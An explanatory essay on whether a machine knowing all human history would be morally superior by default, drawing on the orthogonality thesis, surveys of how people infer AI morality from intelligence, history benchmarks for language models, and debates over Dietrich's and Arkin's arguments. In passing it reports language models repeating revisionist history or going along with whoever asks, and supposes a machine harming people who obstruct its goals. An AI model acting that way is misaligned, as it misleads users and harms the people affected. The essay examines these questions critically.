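# Would a machine with complete knowledge of human history be morally superior to humans by default?

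## What does the claim say, and why does it appeal?

Some people think a machine with enough knowledge would be morally better than humans by default, meaning without anyone deliberately shaping its values. They imagine a machine that knows all of human history but feels none of the fear, anger or prejudice behind so much human violence, and they see no reason why it would repeat the harm people have done to one another. Others reply that knowledge is different from moral goodness, and that a machine could know everything about cruelty and still be indifferent to it.

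Language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots and agents, have made the question less hypothetical. Developers make them in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing, piece by piece, and picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument. Post-training then shapes its behavior, including the values it shows. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses, a "reward model" learns to imitate their ratings, and developers use it to steer the language model toward responses the raters would prefer. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that the ethics of a system made this way still belong to its designers.

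A pretrained model is probably the closest thing to a machine that knows the human record. *Ai & Morality…Are We Expecting Too Much…*, an opinion piece in The Free Press Journal, lists hatred, deception, prejudice and criminal instruction among the contents of such a model's training text, along with compassion and cooperation. It adds that later training can suppress some of the resulting behaviour but cannot undo the exposure.

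### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for the morally superior machine runs like this:

1. The machine knows the whole record of what human beings have done.
2. Human wrongdoing comes from ignorance, emotion and prejudice.
3. The machine has none of these.
4. An agent free of the causes of wrongdoing does right.
5. Therefore the machine is morally superior to human beings.

Every step is open to objection. A model that learned from prejudiced writing may be prejudiced itself, and whether violence comes from emotion is a question for research. The idea of a machine without our inherited faults does have serious defenders, such as the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who has argued that evolution left humans with vices that engineers need not copy. But the fourth step has a flaw that no research on violence could repair. Anyone who accepts it treats the absence of bad motives as the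 presence of good ones, yet a pocket calculator has no bad motives and is not morally good.

Readers easily overlook the step because it works tolerably well for people. If a father shouts at his children when he is frightened about money, removing the fear will probably lead him to treat them well, because he already loves them and the fear was getting in the way. A machine that never felt fear may have no such love to begin with. A change of scope is also easy to miss. Ignorance, emotion and prejudice are supposed to be the causes of *human* wrongdoing, but the fourth step needs a complete list of the causes of wrongdoing in any agent. A machine might harm somebody because they stood between it and its goal, a reason that is absent from the human list or only a small part of it.

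Few people who find the argument attractive state it so bluntly. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, came close in an Arab News column of October 2026. He writes that humans evolved under scarcity, competition and tribal pressure, and that an artificial system need not inherit the resulting drives. In his opinion, the most intelligent people one meets also tend to be among the kindest. He thinks it at least plausible that a far greater intelligence would find violence and domination "inefficient or self-defeating".

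Rafizadeh hedges all of this by saying that nobody has observed intelligence on that scale and accepting that catastrophic outcomes remain possible. His reasoning still has two weaknesses. First, he says he is not using the usual definition of intelligence but doesn't supply another. If a dislike of unnecessary suffering is part of what he means by the word, his intelligent people are kind by definition, and their kindness is not evidence about machines. Second, a machine that gave up violence because violence is inefficient would have only a practical reason for peace, and would lose that reason wherever violence worked. He also mentions a proposal by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that engineers build something like maternal instincts into AI, which would make it good by design.

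*a quick thought about AI alignment*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by extrapolation. It argues that animals harm one another without any moral principle against it, while humans used their intelligence to arrive at such principles but find them hard to live by, partly because human brains still carry pre-human impulses. An artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people across most intellectual work, would reason better and might escape those impulses, so perhaps we should expect it to be more aligned with "(rational) human values" than humans are. The word "rational" lets the writer exclude any human values that don't fit. The writer calls the argument "by no means a strong" one and declines to defend it. One commenter replied by citing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final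 goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). The commenter granted that a moral realist, who believes some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would expect a very superhuman AI to be more moral than people.

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer at Google X, compares machines with political leaders and company bosses. *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he said on a podcast that AI must replace the "evil people at the top". Nordic Business Forum's *Mo Gawdat* summarises a keynote in which he looked forward to a time when people leave leaders' decisions to machines, and rival machines almost instantly talk through a crisis in which human leaders would have let millions die.

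The futurist Jamie Metzl makes the softer claim that AI could help people live more morally. Metzl (2026), in *Why I Co-Authored a Book with ChatGPT*, describes asking GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to draw on "the full spectrum of human history" for the ten fundamental rules most likely to create love, peace, mutual respect and justice if everybody sincerely followed them. The resulting list begins with treating every being with compassion and dignity, and Metzl takes the exercise to support his claim. He may be right, but his prompt had already specified the goals and left it to people to follow the rules sincerely. GPT-5 gave him, at most, good advice about how to reach those goals.

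### What "morally superior" and "by default" could mean

Good advice is one of several things people might mean by calling a machine morally superior. The machine might have better moral judgement, reaching sounder verdicts on right and wrong whether or not it acts on them. It might have better moral motivation, being moved more reliably to do what it judges right because it is right. Or it might show better moral conduct, doing less harm and more good. People often have some of these qualities without having all three. An embezzler can give an excellent talk on honesty, and a shopkeeper can deal fairly for thirty years out of fear of losing customers.

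In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) separated judgement from motivation. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and wrote that it could easily surpass humans in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a matter of cognition. Its original motivations, he wrote, would be up to its designers. Knowledge of history bears most directly on judgement. Concluding that the machine would also have better motivations or conduct requires a further argument, which the five steps above don't contain.

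Good judgement in a machine is harder to establish than it looks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of seeing human qualities in AI, cautions that an AI's apt answers to moral questions do not show the understanding or concern they would suggest in a person. Lu goes further and denies that current language models reason morally at all, because they do not work out for themselves which principles to follow. That test is demanding, since many people took their principles from their parents without working them out for themselves, and most of us would still say that they reason about right and wrong. Lu thinks the machines' shortfall need not last, and sees no good reason to presume that AI will match or overtake people in other abilities but not in ethical ones.

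The claim also depends on whom the machine is compared with. The average person is a fairly low standard, and a steady temper and wide knowledge might go some way toward meeting it. But some of the best people hid strangers from the police at the risk of their own lives, which takes more than an absence of spite. Gawdat criticizes the people who run states and companies, so the comparison also includes institutions. An army can do terrible things while most of its soldiers are decent people, so a machine might behave better than an army without being a better moral agent than anyone in it. A court with rules of evidence and a right of appeal may reach fairer results than any one judge would alone, so a machine that improved on the average person might still fall short of the court.

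"By default" is just as open to interpretation. On the strongest reading, it covers any possible design, so a machine with complete knowledge would be good whatever goals its makers had given it. A single possible machine that knew everything and behaved badly would refute this. On a more modest reading, the phrase can refer to a system that nobody has trained in values, such as a language model after pretraining alone. This is the natural meaning of the words, and the one that makes the claim both interesting and open to evidence. The weakest reading includes systems as developers now build them, with post-training. Good behaviour by today's chatbots supports only this reading, which hardly counts as "by default" because developers put so much work into making chatbots behave well.

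These readings are easy to confuse. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that language models "by default give ethical answers" because a model that learns to imitate human argument also learns the values implicit in it. That part of the explanation concerns pretraining. The paper adds that models select answers likely to satisfy their users, a tendency Lu traces to training on human preference data, which is part of post-training. The whole explanation therefore applies to finished products, and it leaves open how a model would behave if nobody had trained it to please users.

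### Why people expect clever machines to be good

Researchers have only recently begun to study the argument's appeal in experiments. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence, and registered their plans for all nine in advance. They report a total of 3,895 participants, though the numbers for the separate studies add up to 3,913. All the participants were adults in the United Kingdom, recruited online.

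Participants read varying descriptions of an AI's intelligence and then said how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI to be. In the first of four pilots, some read that experts expected AI to overtake the cleverest humans, perhaps soon, while others read that AI would not develop humanlike intelligence in the near future. In the second, a fictional system called OmegaAI either made a breakthrough in vaccine research or produced biological nonsense. In other studies, participants rated OmegaAI, read that a technical advance had made it superintelligent, and rated it again. The five main studies also included a human counterpart, Tom, who in one study became superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill.

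In every study, people expected a more intelligent system to be more moral, but the size of the effect varied a good deal. On a scale from 1 to 7, average expected morality rose from 2.57 under the pessimistic forecast to 3.20 under the optimistic one, but only from 3.22 to 3.46 when a system comparable to ChatGPT became superintelligent.

Participants may have been sensibly assuming that a cleverer machine would understand moral rules better. To address this, Myers and Everett told participants in their later studies to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. They also measured two sides of morality separately. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions, which is close to what moral judgement requires. For moral motivation, they asked about concern to avoid harm, help others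 and be fair, and an agent has no obvious reason to care more about anyone just because it gets better at reaching its goals.

Participants still expected both competence and motivation to rise, competence more than motivation. In the study that compared ratings before and after a boost in intelligence, the effect on expected motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom (Cohen's *d* of 1.07 against 0.56, measured in standard deviations). In the last study, participants directly rated how much the boost would change each trait. The gap between the AI and the man disappeared, but participants still expected greater intelligence to make the AI more motivated to do good.

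Trust mostly rose with intelligence too, although it fell from 3.82 to 3.64 in the pilot with the ChatGPT-like system. Expected danger rose in four of the nine studies, fell slightly in two, and showed no clear change in the rest. Myers and Everett suggest that these results are mixed because people expect a more intelligent AI to be more capable of harm but less inclined to cause it.

None of this shows a popular belief that machines would be morally superior. Participants also compared the AI with an average human on a scale from −3 (much less moral) to +3 (much more). Future AI scored −1.16 even after the optimistic forecast. OmegaAI scored −0.76 after its vaccine breakthrough, a story that made it look useful as well as clever. In the first main study, a highly intelligent AI also scored −0.76, while a highly intelligent Tom scored +0.60. People rated the machine as more moral when it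 was described as cleverer, but still as less moral than an average human. However, they were answering questionnaires about invented cases, and the descriptions raised the machine's general intelligence, which is different from complete knowledge of history.

The inference from intelligence to morality has some basis when it is made about human beings. People depend on cooperation, as Myers and Everett point out, so someone who disregards moral reasons is often being unwise as well. And someone who hears that a person is intelligent also assumes, without noticing, that the person had a childhood among other people, feels pain and needs friends. People with that background usually have some concern for others, though Myers and Everett cite the exception of people with psychopathy, who can understand moral norms quite well without feeling any pull to follow them. A machine has no such background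 to assume. Its intelligence, as Myers and Everett defined the term for their participants, is how well it pursues a goal, whatever that goal is.

The mistake is hard to notice because it currently often leads to roughly the right answer. More capable AI systems now in use do tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate work by developers, including training on human feedback and red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They say that an equally capable model without such training would not show the same agreement, though they did not test this themselves. If they are right, people who trust a chatbot because it is clever are trusting it for the wrong reason, and would also wrongly trust an equally clever model released without safety training. They might also see less need to demand that companies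 keep funding the work that made the chatbot trustworthy.

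## What would complete knowledge of history contain, and what would it teach?

The argument assumes a machine that knows everything human beings have done. A machine that learns from text could not know all this, because most of what people did was never written down. Writing is only about 5,400 years old and speech at least 50,000, according to SAPIENS's *Why AI Will Never Fully Capture Human Language*, and only around half of the world's roughly 7,100 languages have a written form. Miton observes in *Your body is an archive* that most of the practical skills our distant ancestors learned, from farming to healing wounds, never reached us.

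"Complete knowledge of history" can mean knowledge of everything that happened, including what a Roman slave told her daughter about their owner, or knowledge of everything on record, which includes only what people wrote down and preserved. The argument that the machine would be morally superior is appealing because of the first kind of knowledge, but a language model could at best have the second.

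### Who made the record

The gaps would matter less if they were random, but in *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that power shapes them. He identified four moments when silences enter history: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when later generations decide which events were significant.

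Few of the people enslaved in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, could write, so most of the surviving documents come from planters, merchants and officials. A planter's inventory might give a man's name, estimated age, trade and price, but not his opinion of the planter. Officials filed the papers that helped them govern, and historians working from those files could reconstruct the sugar trade far more easily than the hopes of the people who cut the cane. In 1791 the enslaved people began a revolution that ended slavery in the colony and led to an independent state in 1804, but Western historians passed over it for a long time. Trouillot thinks Europeans found the revolution unthinkable even while it was happening, and that the people who wrote the original sources therefore treated it as insignificant.

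Even the plainest description of events depends on the missing opinions. Trouillot gives the example of a strike. Workers who stay at home are on strike only if they think they are striking, since they might have stayed at home because of snow. Likewise, an overseer's tally of burnt fields and missing labourers could describe a revolution or a string of unconnected escapes, depending on what the people meant to do.

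A machine that had read everything could repair some of this. Trouillot used evidence already in the documents he studied to piece together the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the revolution. A system able to compare every surviving page might do the same for thousands of forgotten people, far more than any human scholar could. It would also have physical evidence, such as buildings, bodies and censuses, which limits what anyone can plausibly claim about the past.

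Reading can't recover a conversation that nobody wrote down. Facts alone also don't determine which events matter, a point Trouillot makes about Disney's planned theme park on American history. He could imagine the park being as factually sound as the average history book, but he still did not think accuracy was the main issue.

### How well language models know history

Language models fall well short of knowing even the written record. The best-known test of their expert knowledge of history is *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues. It uses part of Seshat, a databank that historians and research assistants have been compiling since 2011. That part holds about 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, mostly from between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution.

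Each question is about whether a given society had some feature, such as writing, at a given time. The possible answers are "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", so answering correctly requires knowledge of how good the evidence is as well as what historians believe. This is worth testing because so much of history is inference. Estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population, for instance, range from 50 million to more than 150 million.

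Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024 using balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success across the four answers so that it can't raise its score by always picking the most common one. Guessing would score 25%. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 33.6%, and the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0%. Dropping the "inferred" answers left a choice between present and absent, and the best score was then 63.2%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8% on a separate test of high-school world history, so a model can do well on textbook history and still do poorly on the scholarship behind it.

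GPT-4 Turbo did best on Latin America (49.2%), worst on Oceania (38.0%) and second worst on Sub-Saharan Africa (42.6%). Perhaps surprisingly, it did not do especially well on Europe. It was also less accurate for the years from 1500 to 2000 than for most earlier periods, although far more documents survive from those centuries. The answer key is limited too, because Seshat's compilers worked mostly from English-language sources and experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the data points. A model with a perfect score would know what a group of scholars concluded from the surviving evidence, which falls short of knowing what happened.

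Newer models do far better on some tests. *Lost in Historical Time* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.6%, and every model placed at or above the 94th percentile of the students, who averaged 44.1%. The exams and official answers are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Most models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points, although the gap was negligible for the top two.

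On one question, the models had to identify which of three documents was written first. Three models always got it right, one got it right once in three attempts, and the other four, including the overall winner, never did. On another question, six of the eight models worked out a chronological order from what the sources described and ignored who had written them. They treated the sources as direct views of the past and overlooked that someone had made each one at a particular time for a particular purpose. A reader with that habit would find it hard to notice what a planter left out of his inventory.

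Some essay topics called for an argument against a proposed thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of its attempts. The examiners' marking scheme hardly penalised this. Essays on the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for essays on the right side.

Scores fall again on harder questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, which selected the country's officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote the questions and 10,891 marking criteria. The best model scored about 28 out of 100 on the main tasks, and the best combination of model and prompt scored about 36. The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting accounts, where most met only 2% to 12% of the criteria.

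Those numbers are less bad than they look, because each question has about 27 criteria and even a good answer will miss many of them. The marker was also a language model, whose marks tracked the historians' only fairly closely (a correlation of 0.77). Gao and colleagues also put questions to around 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, but were far worse than historians with access to reference works at explaining terms and getting facts right.

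*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) helps explain such conflicting results. It compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fall sharply when questions are new to the models, cover global rather than Western history, or ask for open answers. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is beyond current models. That is probably too strong, given how the best of them compared with Gao's historians, and developers have released stronger models since. Recall also matters less when a model can look things up. Willison (2025) stresses that one historian who used these tools gave the model the original documents rather than relying on its memory.

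A future system might well know the historical record almost perfectly. Its knowledge would still depend on which records its makers gave it. For example, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose training text stops at that year. The system would also have to work out what the record implies for a case nobody has seen before.

### Munich or 1914?

In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in return for peace. He occupied Prague six months later and invaded Poland within a year of the agreement. Many politicians drew the lesson that appeasement invites war and that countries should stand firm early.

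The summer of 1914 suggests a different lesson, which is to slow down and leave the other side a way out. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, Russia mobilised to support Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain joined the war when German troops entered Belgium. Each government thought that backing down would be dangerous. On this reading, escalation brought a war nobody wanted. Historians still argue over that, since some believe that leaders in Berlin and Vienna knowingly risked war.

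Suppose a government today masses troops on its border and demands a province from its neighbour. Someone who remembers Munich will advise the neighbour's allies to send forces at once, while someone who remembers 1914 will warn that this may start the war they are trying to prevent. Both can be right about every fact of the case they cite. Firmness works against an opponent whose demands grow each time others meet them, but it backfires against one who is arming out of fear, because that opponent sees it as preparation to attack. To choose between the lessons, the allies need to know which kind of opponent they are facing, and they can't learn that from 1938 or 1914.

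Leaders have had to make this choice under great pressure. In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Kennedy had been reading Barbara Tuchman's history of how war broke out in 1914, and his brother Robert later recalled that the president was determined not to give anyone material for a similar book about Cuba. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which was one of the best arguments for caution. Kennedy did not know this, and nobody could have learned it by studying 1914 more closely, because it was a fact about the present.

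The choice of analogy seems to affect what leaders do as well as how they defend it. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of problem they have. His main case is the American decision to go to war in Vietnam in 1965. Drawing on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, Khong contends that analogies to Munich, the Korean War and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, can explain the officials' choices. According to a set of reader's notes on the book, also titled *Analogies at War*, Munich was a lesson against appeasement and Korea favoured gradual escalation, and these two overshadowed the warning from Dien Bien Phu, which was also available to the officials. They already had the relevant history, including the part that weighed against their decision,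 but they lacked a good way to decide how much weight each case deserved.

An analogy can mislead even when it rests on a correct account of the earlier case. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major Communist powers directed the war in Korea, even overriding local aims, but that the war in Vietnam had local roots. If that is right, officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea could have understood Korea correctly and still been wrong about Vietnam.

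A defender of the machine could fairly reply that presidents reason from two or three famous cases because those are the ones they remember. A machine with the whole record could examine thousands of crises and work out how often concessions led to further demands and how often firmness led to war. This would be a great improvement on arguing over Munich, and might be among the most useful things the machine could do.

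Counting still requires somebody to decide which crises are similar enough to count together, such as whether a dispute between nuclear powers belongs with one between kingdoms with cavalry. "Appeasement invites war" is also a claim about cause and effect, so it depends partly on what would have happened if Britain and France had fought in 1938. They did not fight, so even a perfect record of history would not show how that war would have gone. A machine could make a well-informed estimate, as historians do, but the estimate would go beyond the record. Even a reliable estimate of the odds would not settle how much risk of a general war is worth taking to keep a small country free, because that depends on values as well as facts.

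### Lessons in domination

An aggressor could also learn from Munich that threats can work against governments that dread another war. People can put much of history to opposite uses in this way. A planter who studied the Haitian Revolution might conclude that slavery is monstrous because people will risk death to stop being property, or just as easily that he should prevent a revolt by stopping his field hands from meeting at night.

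Slaveholders learned from revolts in this way. After Nat Turner, a preacher, led a rebellion of enslaved people in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislators banned Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching or holding their own religious meetings. A century later, Nazi lawyers discussed American race laws while preparing their own. Both groups studied the past with some care and took from it lessons that served the aims they already had.

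A machine with complete knowledge of history would know every such technique, including the ones that worked so well that few people remember the victims. It would also know the arguments against them. Its goals would determine which of these it used, and knowing more about the past would make it better at using either.

### The case for history as a moral teacher

History can still improve people's moral judgement, for example by showing consequences that nobody could see at the time. Crowds cheered Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, when he came home from Munich. A reader today knows what happened to the Czechs afterwards and can't take quite the same pleasure in the scene. Someone who has followed many decisions to their results should be slower to mistake relief for success, and a machine could follow far more of them than any person.

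History also exposes false beliefs that people have used to excuse cruelty. Defenders of slavery did not usually admit to hurting people for money, but said that the enslaved were content or were incapable of governing themselves. The Haitian Revolution publicly refuted both claims. Persecutors have often relied on similar falsehoods, about plots that never existed or natural differences that nobody ever found, and a machine with an accurate record could check each story as it appeared. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because if a policy's only justification is false, anyone who learns the truth can no longer justify the policy.

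The record also preserves victims' testimony. Perpetrators' files may give the date and the number of dead, but survivors can describe what was done to them and what they lost. Trouillot thought any competent description of a strike needs this kind of first-person account. Testimony also makes denial harder. Trouillot insisted that anyone who invents a massacre and the archives to support it has produced a fake, not just another version of events. The standards of evidence that expose such a fake protect the memory of real massacres.

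A language model may have the facts and still not report them. *Preserving Historical Truth* tested models on 500 contested events from 45 countries, each with a factual account and a revisionist one that distorts or omits established facts. The test asked about every event in eleven ways, and how often medium-sized models repeated the revisionist version varied with the model, the country and the kind of prompt. A model that goes along with whoever is asking, as several did in the Polish essays, would be an unreliable source however much history it had learned.

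All three benefits also depend on the reader. Knowing the consequences matters only to a reader who cares what happens to the Czechs, and testimony works only on a reader who can be moved by it. Even exposing false excuses helps only with those who feel they need an excuse. A slaveholder who told himself that his workers were happy at least thought their happiness was relevant, so the truth could trouble him. A machine that gave no weight to their happiness could learn the same truth and not change its behavior. Whether learning more history makes people behave better is a question for research.

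## Does human violence come from emotions and prejudices that a machine would lack?

How a machine used its knowledge of history would depend on its motives. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who thinks engineers need not copy our vices, argues from evolution that such a machine would lack the drives behind human violence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin bases a similar argument on the behaviour of soldiers in war.

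### Would a machine escape our evolutionary past?

Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, describes moral growth as the discovery that other people are as real as oneself. A child learns that others have fears and hopes too, and then takes the harder step of concluding that these matter. Dietrich thinks people can only partly accept this, because evolution gave them strong preferences for their relatives, for their own group and for mating. He blames the first for the abuse of stepchildren, the second for racism and the third for rape.

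A machine would have no such ancestry, so it would not be inclined toward any of them. People took thousands of years to work out that slavery is wrong, but Dietrich expects a moral machine to know this as soon as it considered the idea. He concludes that humans have a duty to build such machines and then bring about their own extinction, though one can accept the argument about evolution without accepting that conclusion.

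Researchers dispute all three of Dietrich's examples in *After the Humans are Gone*. On stepchildren, he relies on the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who found that stepfathers killed children at far higher rates than genetic fathers. Hans Temrin and colleagues found no such difference in Swedish child homicides, but Daly and Wilson contested their analysis. Dietrich's account of rape follows Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer, whose critics replied that a drive to reproduce can't explain attacks on men, young children or older women. He allows that rape may be only a by-product of evolved traits, but almost everything people do is such a by-product, including reading. Many biologists also doubt that competition between groups shaped human nature as strongly as he says.

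Even if Dietrich is right about all three, the same preferences also produce some of the best things people do. Parents get up at night for their babies partly because they prefer their own kin, and Dietrich credits selection between groups with producing altruism. A machine without these preferences would have no inherited reason to either hurt a stepchild or feed one. Dietrich recognizes this and says engineers would have to add sympathy.

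His plan for building the machine also undercuts the claim that it would be morally superior by default. He expects researchers to discover the algorithms governing the human mind and then, "with careful diligence", to remove at least some of the parts responsible for our worst behaviour. A machine copied from the human mind would therefore have our vices unless somebody removed them. Even then, he thinks a society of such machines would probably contain some bad ones.

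A larger gap is that he limits his thesis to statistically common wrongs, such as lying, assault and ordinary murder. He leaves out Hitler, Pol Pot and the September 11 attackers, whose evil he says science can't yet explain. But most of us are thinking of these people when we hope that a machine would not repeat history.

### Could a robot be more humane than a soldier?

Arkin, who directed a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicts in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots will be able to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly.

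A soldier who isn't sure whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for a clearer view, and its commander can sacrifice it. Engineers can also leave out the anger and fear that impair soldiers' judgement. Arkin adds that robots need not share people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His other reasons have more to do with equipment than character. Robots could have better sensors, process information faster, and report violations by the human soldiers around them.

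Arkin cites a survey that a US Army team carried out in Iraq in 2006 as evidence of how badly soldiers can behave. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin also reports that 17% favoured treating all noncombatants as insurgents, and that well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

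Published accounts of the survey differ slightly. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13% of soldiers had damaged property, which is higher than the 10% for all mistreatment. It also found that only 44% were willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. Arkin's general point holds with either set of figures, because both show a good deal of room for improvement in soldiers' conduct.

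The survey partly supports Arkin's view of anger. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. If anger caused the whole difference and a third of the soldiers were very angry, reducing their anger to the low level would prevent only about a quarter of the mistreatment. A robot with no anger might do better, since even low-anger soldiers have some. The angrier soldiers may also have seen worse fighting. When Warner and colleagues studied one brigade more closely, the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of mistreatment, and post-traumatic stress disorder made no clear difference once they allowed for combat. They did not test anger separately, and they mention veterans who describe uncontrollable rage after losing a close friend, so their result neither confirms Arkin's explanation nor rules it out.

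### The objections to Arkin, and his reply

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, thinks this evidence about soldiers proves little about robots. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that it makes no sense to call a machine "humane", because the word implies kindness or mercy. He also criticizes Arkin's proposal to give robots a sense of guilt. The "guilt" is a single number that rises each time the robot breaks a rule, and the robot depends on people to tell it when it has broken one. Once the number reaches a fixed limit, the robot stops firing.

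Sharkey compares such a robot to a thermostat. A court might force the owner of a freezing care home to install one that keeps the rooms at a safe temperature, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He is right, and this is a good reason not to credit the robot with moral motivation. But the thermostat would still keep the residents warmer, and Arkin's argument mainly requires the robot to behave more ethically than a soldier.

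Other objections concern how robots would behave in war. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding human intentions. Sharkey adds that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to program. Machine perception has improved enormously since then, so flat claims about what robots cannot recognise are less convincing now. Sharkey's worry about proportionality holds up better, because a commander has to judge whether the military value of destroying a bridge justifies the civilian deaths it will cause, and sensors cannot measure that. Sharkey also asks who would be accountable for a mistake, since the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame the others.

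Arkin replies in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that a robot only has to comply with the law better than soldiers do in narrow situations, which doesn't require the full moral faculties of a human being. He wants a human to always be responsible for its use. Arkin (2015) suggests clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use the robots alongside soldiers, and only in wars between states, where the robots would meet fewer civilians. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the technology can help, and Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, accepts a ban if the technology can't reduce harm to civilians.

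These limits make Arkin's position much easier to defend. They also make it almost the opposite of the claim that machines would be good by default, because the robot's good conduct depends entirely on engineers building in the law and commanders choosing missions where it is unlikely to go wrong.

Sharkey would rather spend the money on training soldiers, and there is some evidence that this works. In late 2007 an American general in Iraq had all his troops discuss battlefield ethics in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Their own leaders ran the sessions using clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share admitting to unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian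 rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The share admitting to hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Soldiers were not randomly assigned to the training, and some may only have learned which answers their leaders wanted. But the second group presumably still felt fear and anger, since they had seen more combat than the first group on several measures. If the improvement was real, soldiers can behave considerably better without losing their emotions.

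Some emotions also hold soldiers back. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have questioned how its author, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at his numbers. Arkin treats this reluctance as a weakness in soldiers, but it benefited the men they did not shoot at. Weapons have often made killing easier by weakening such feelings. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) traces how weapons, from stones to aerial bombing, let people kill from increasing distances. Arkin himself cites research suggesting that people who kill from a great distance can avoid regret by pretending their targets are not human, which a robot would not need to do.

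### Violence in cold blood

Arkin's own sources suggest that much killing requires no strong feeling. He reproduces a list from Hugo Slim's *Killing Civilians* (2008) of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war. The list includes revenge and lust for power, but armies and militias also kill civilians to frighten the survivors into obedience, to gain a strategic advantage, to make up for being the weaker side, to loot, or to get rid of people who might become fighters later.

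Arkin says these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so. He may be right about revenge. But the strategic reasons are calculations, and a machine that could plan how to win a war could make them too. It would reject a plan to starve a city only if its goals or rules counted against starving people, which is why Arkin wants engineers to build in the laws of war.

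In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2017), the biological anthropologist Richard Wrangham makes a similar distinction for human violence as a whole, separating reactive aggression from proactive, or planned, aggression. In an interview with The Ecologist, *The evolution of human aggression*, he describes reactive aggression as spontaneous, "hot" and always emotional, often involving a loss of temper. People use planned aggression to achieve a goal, such as getting a resource when someone is in the way.

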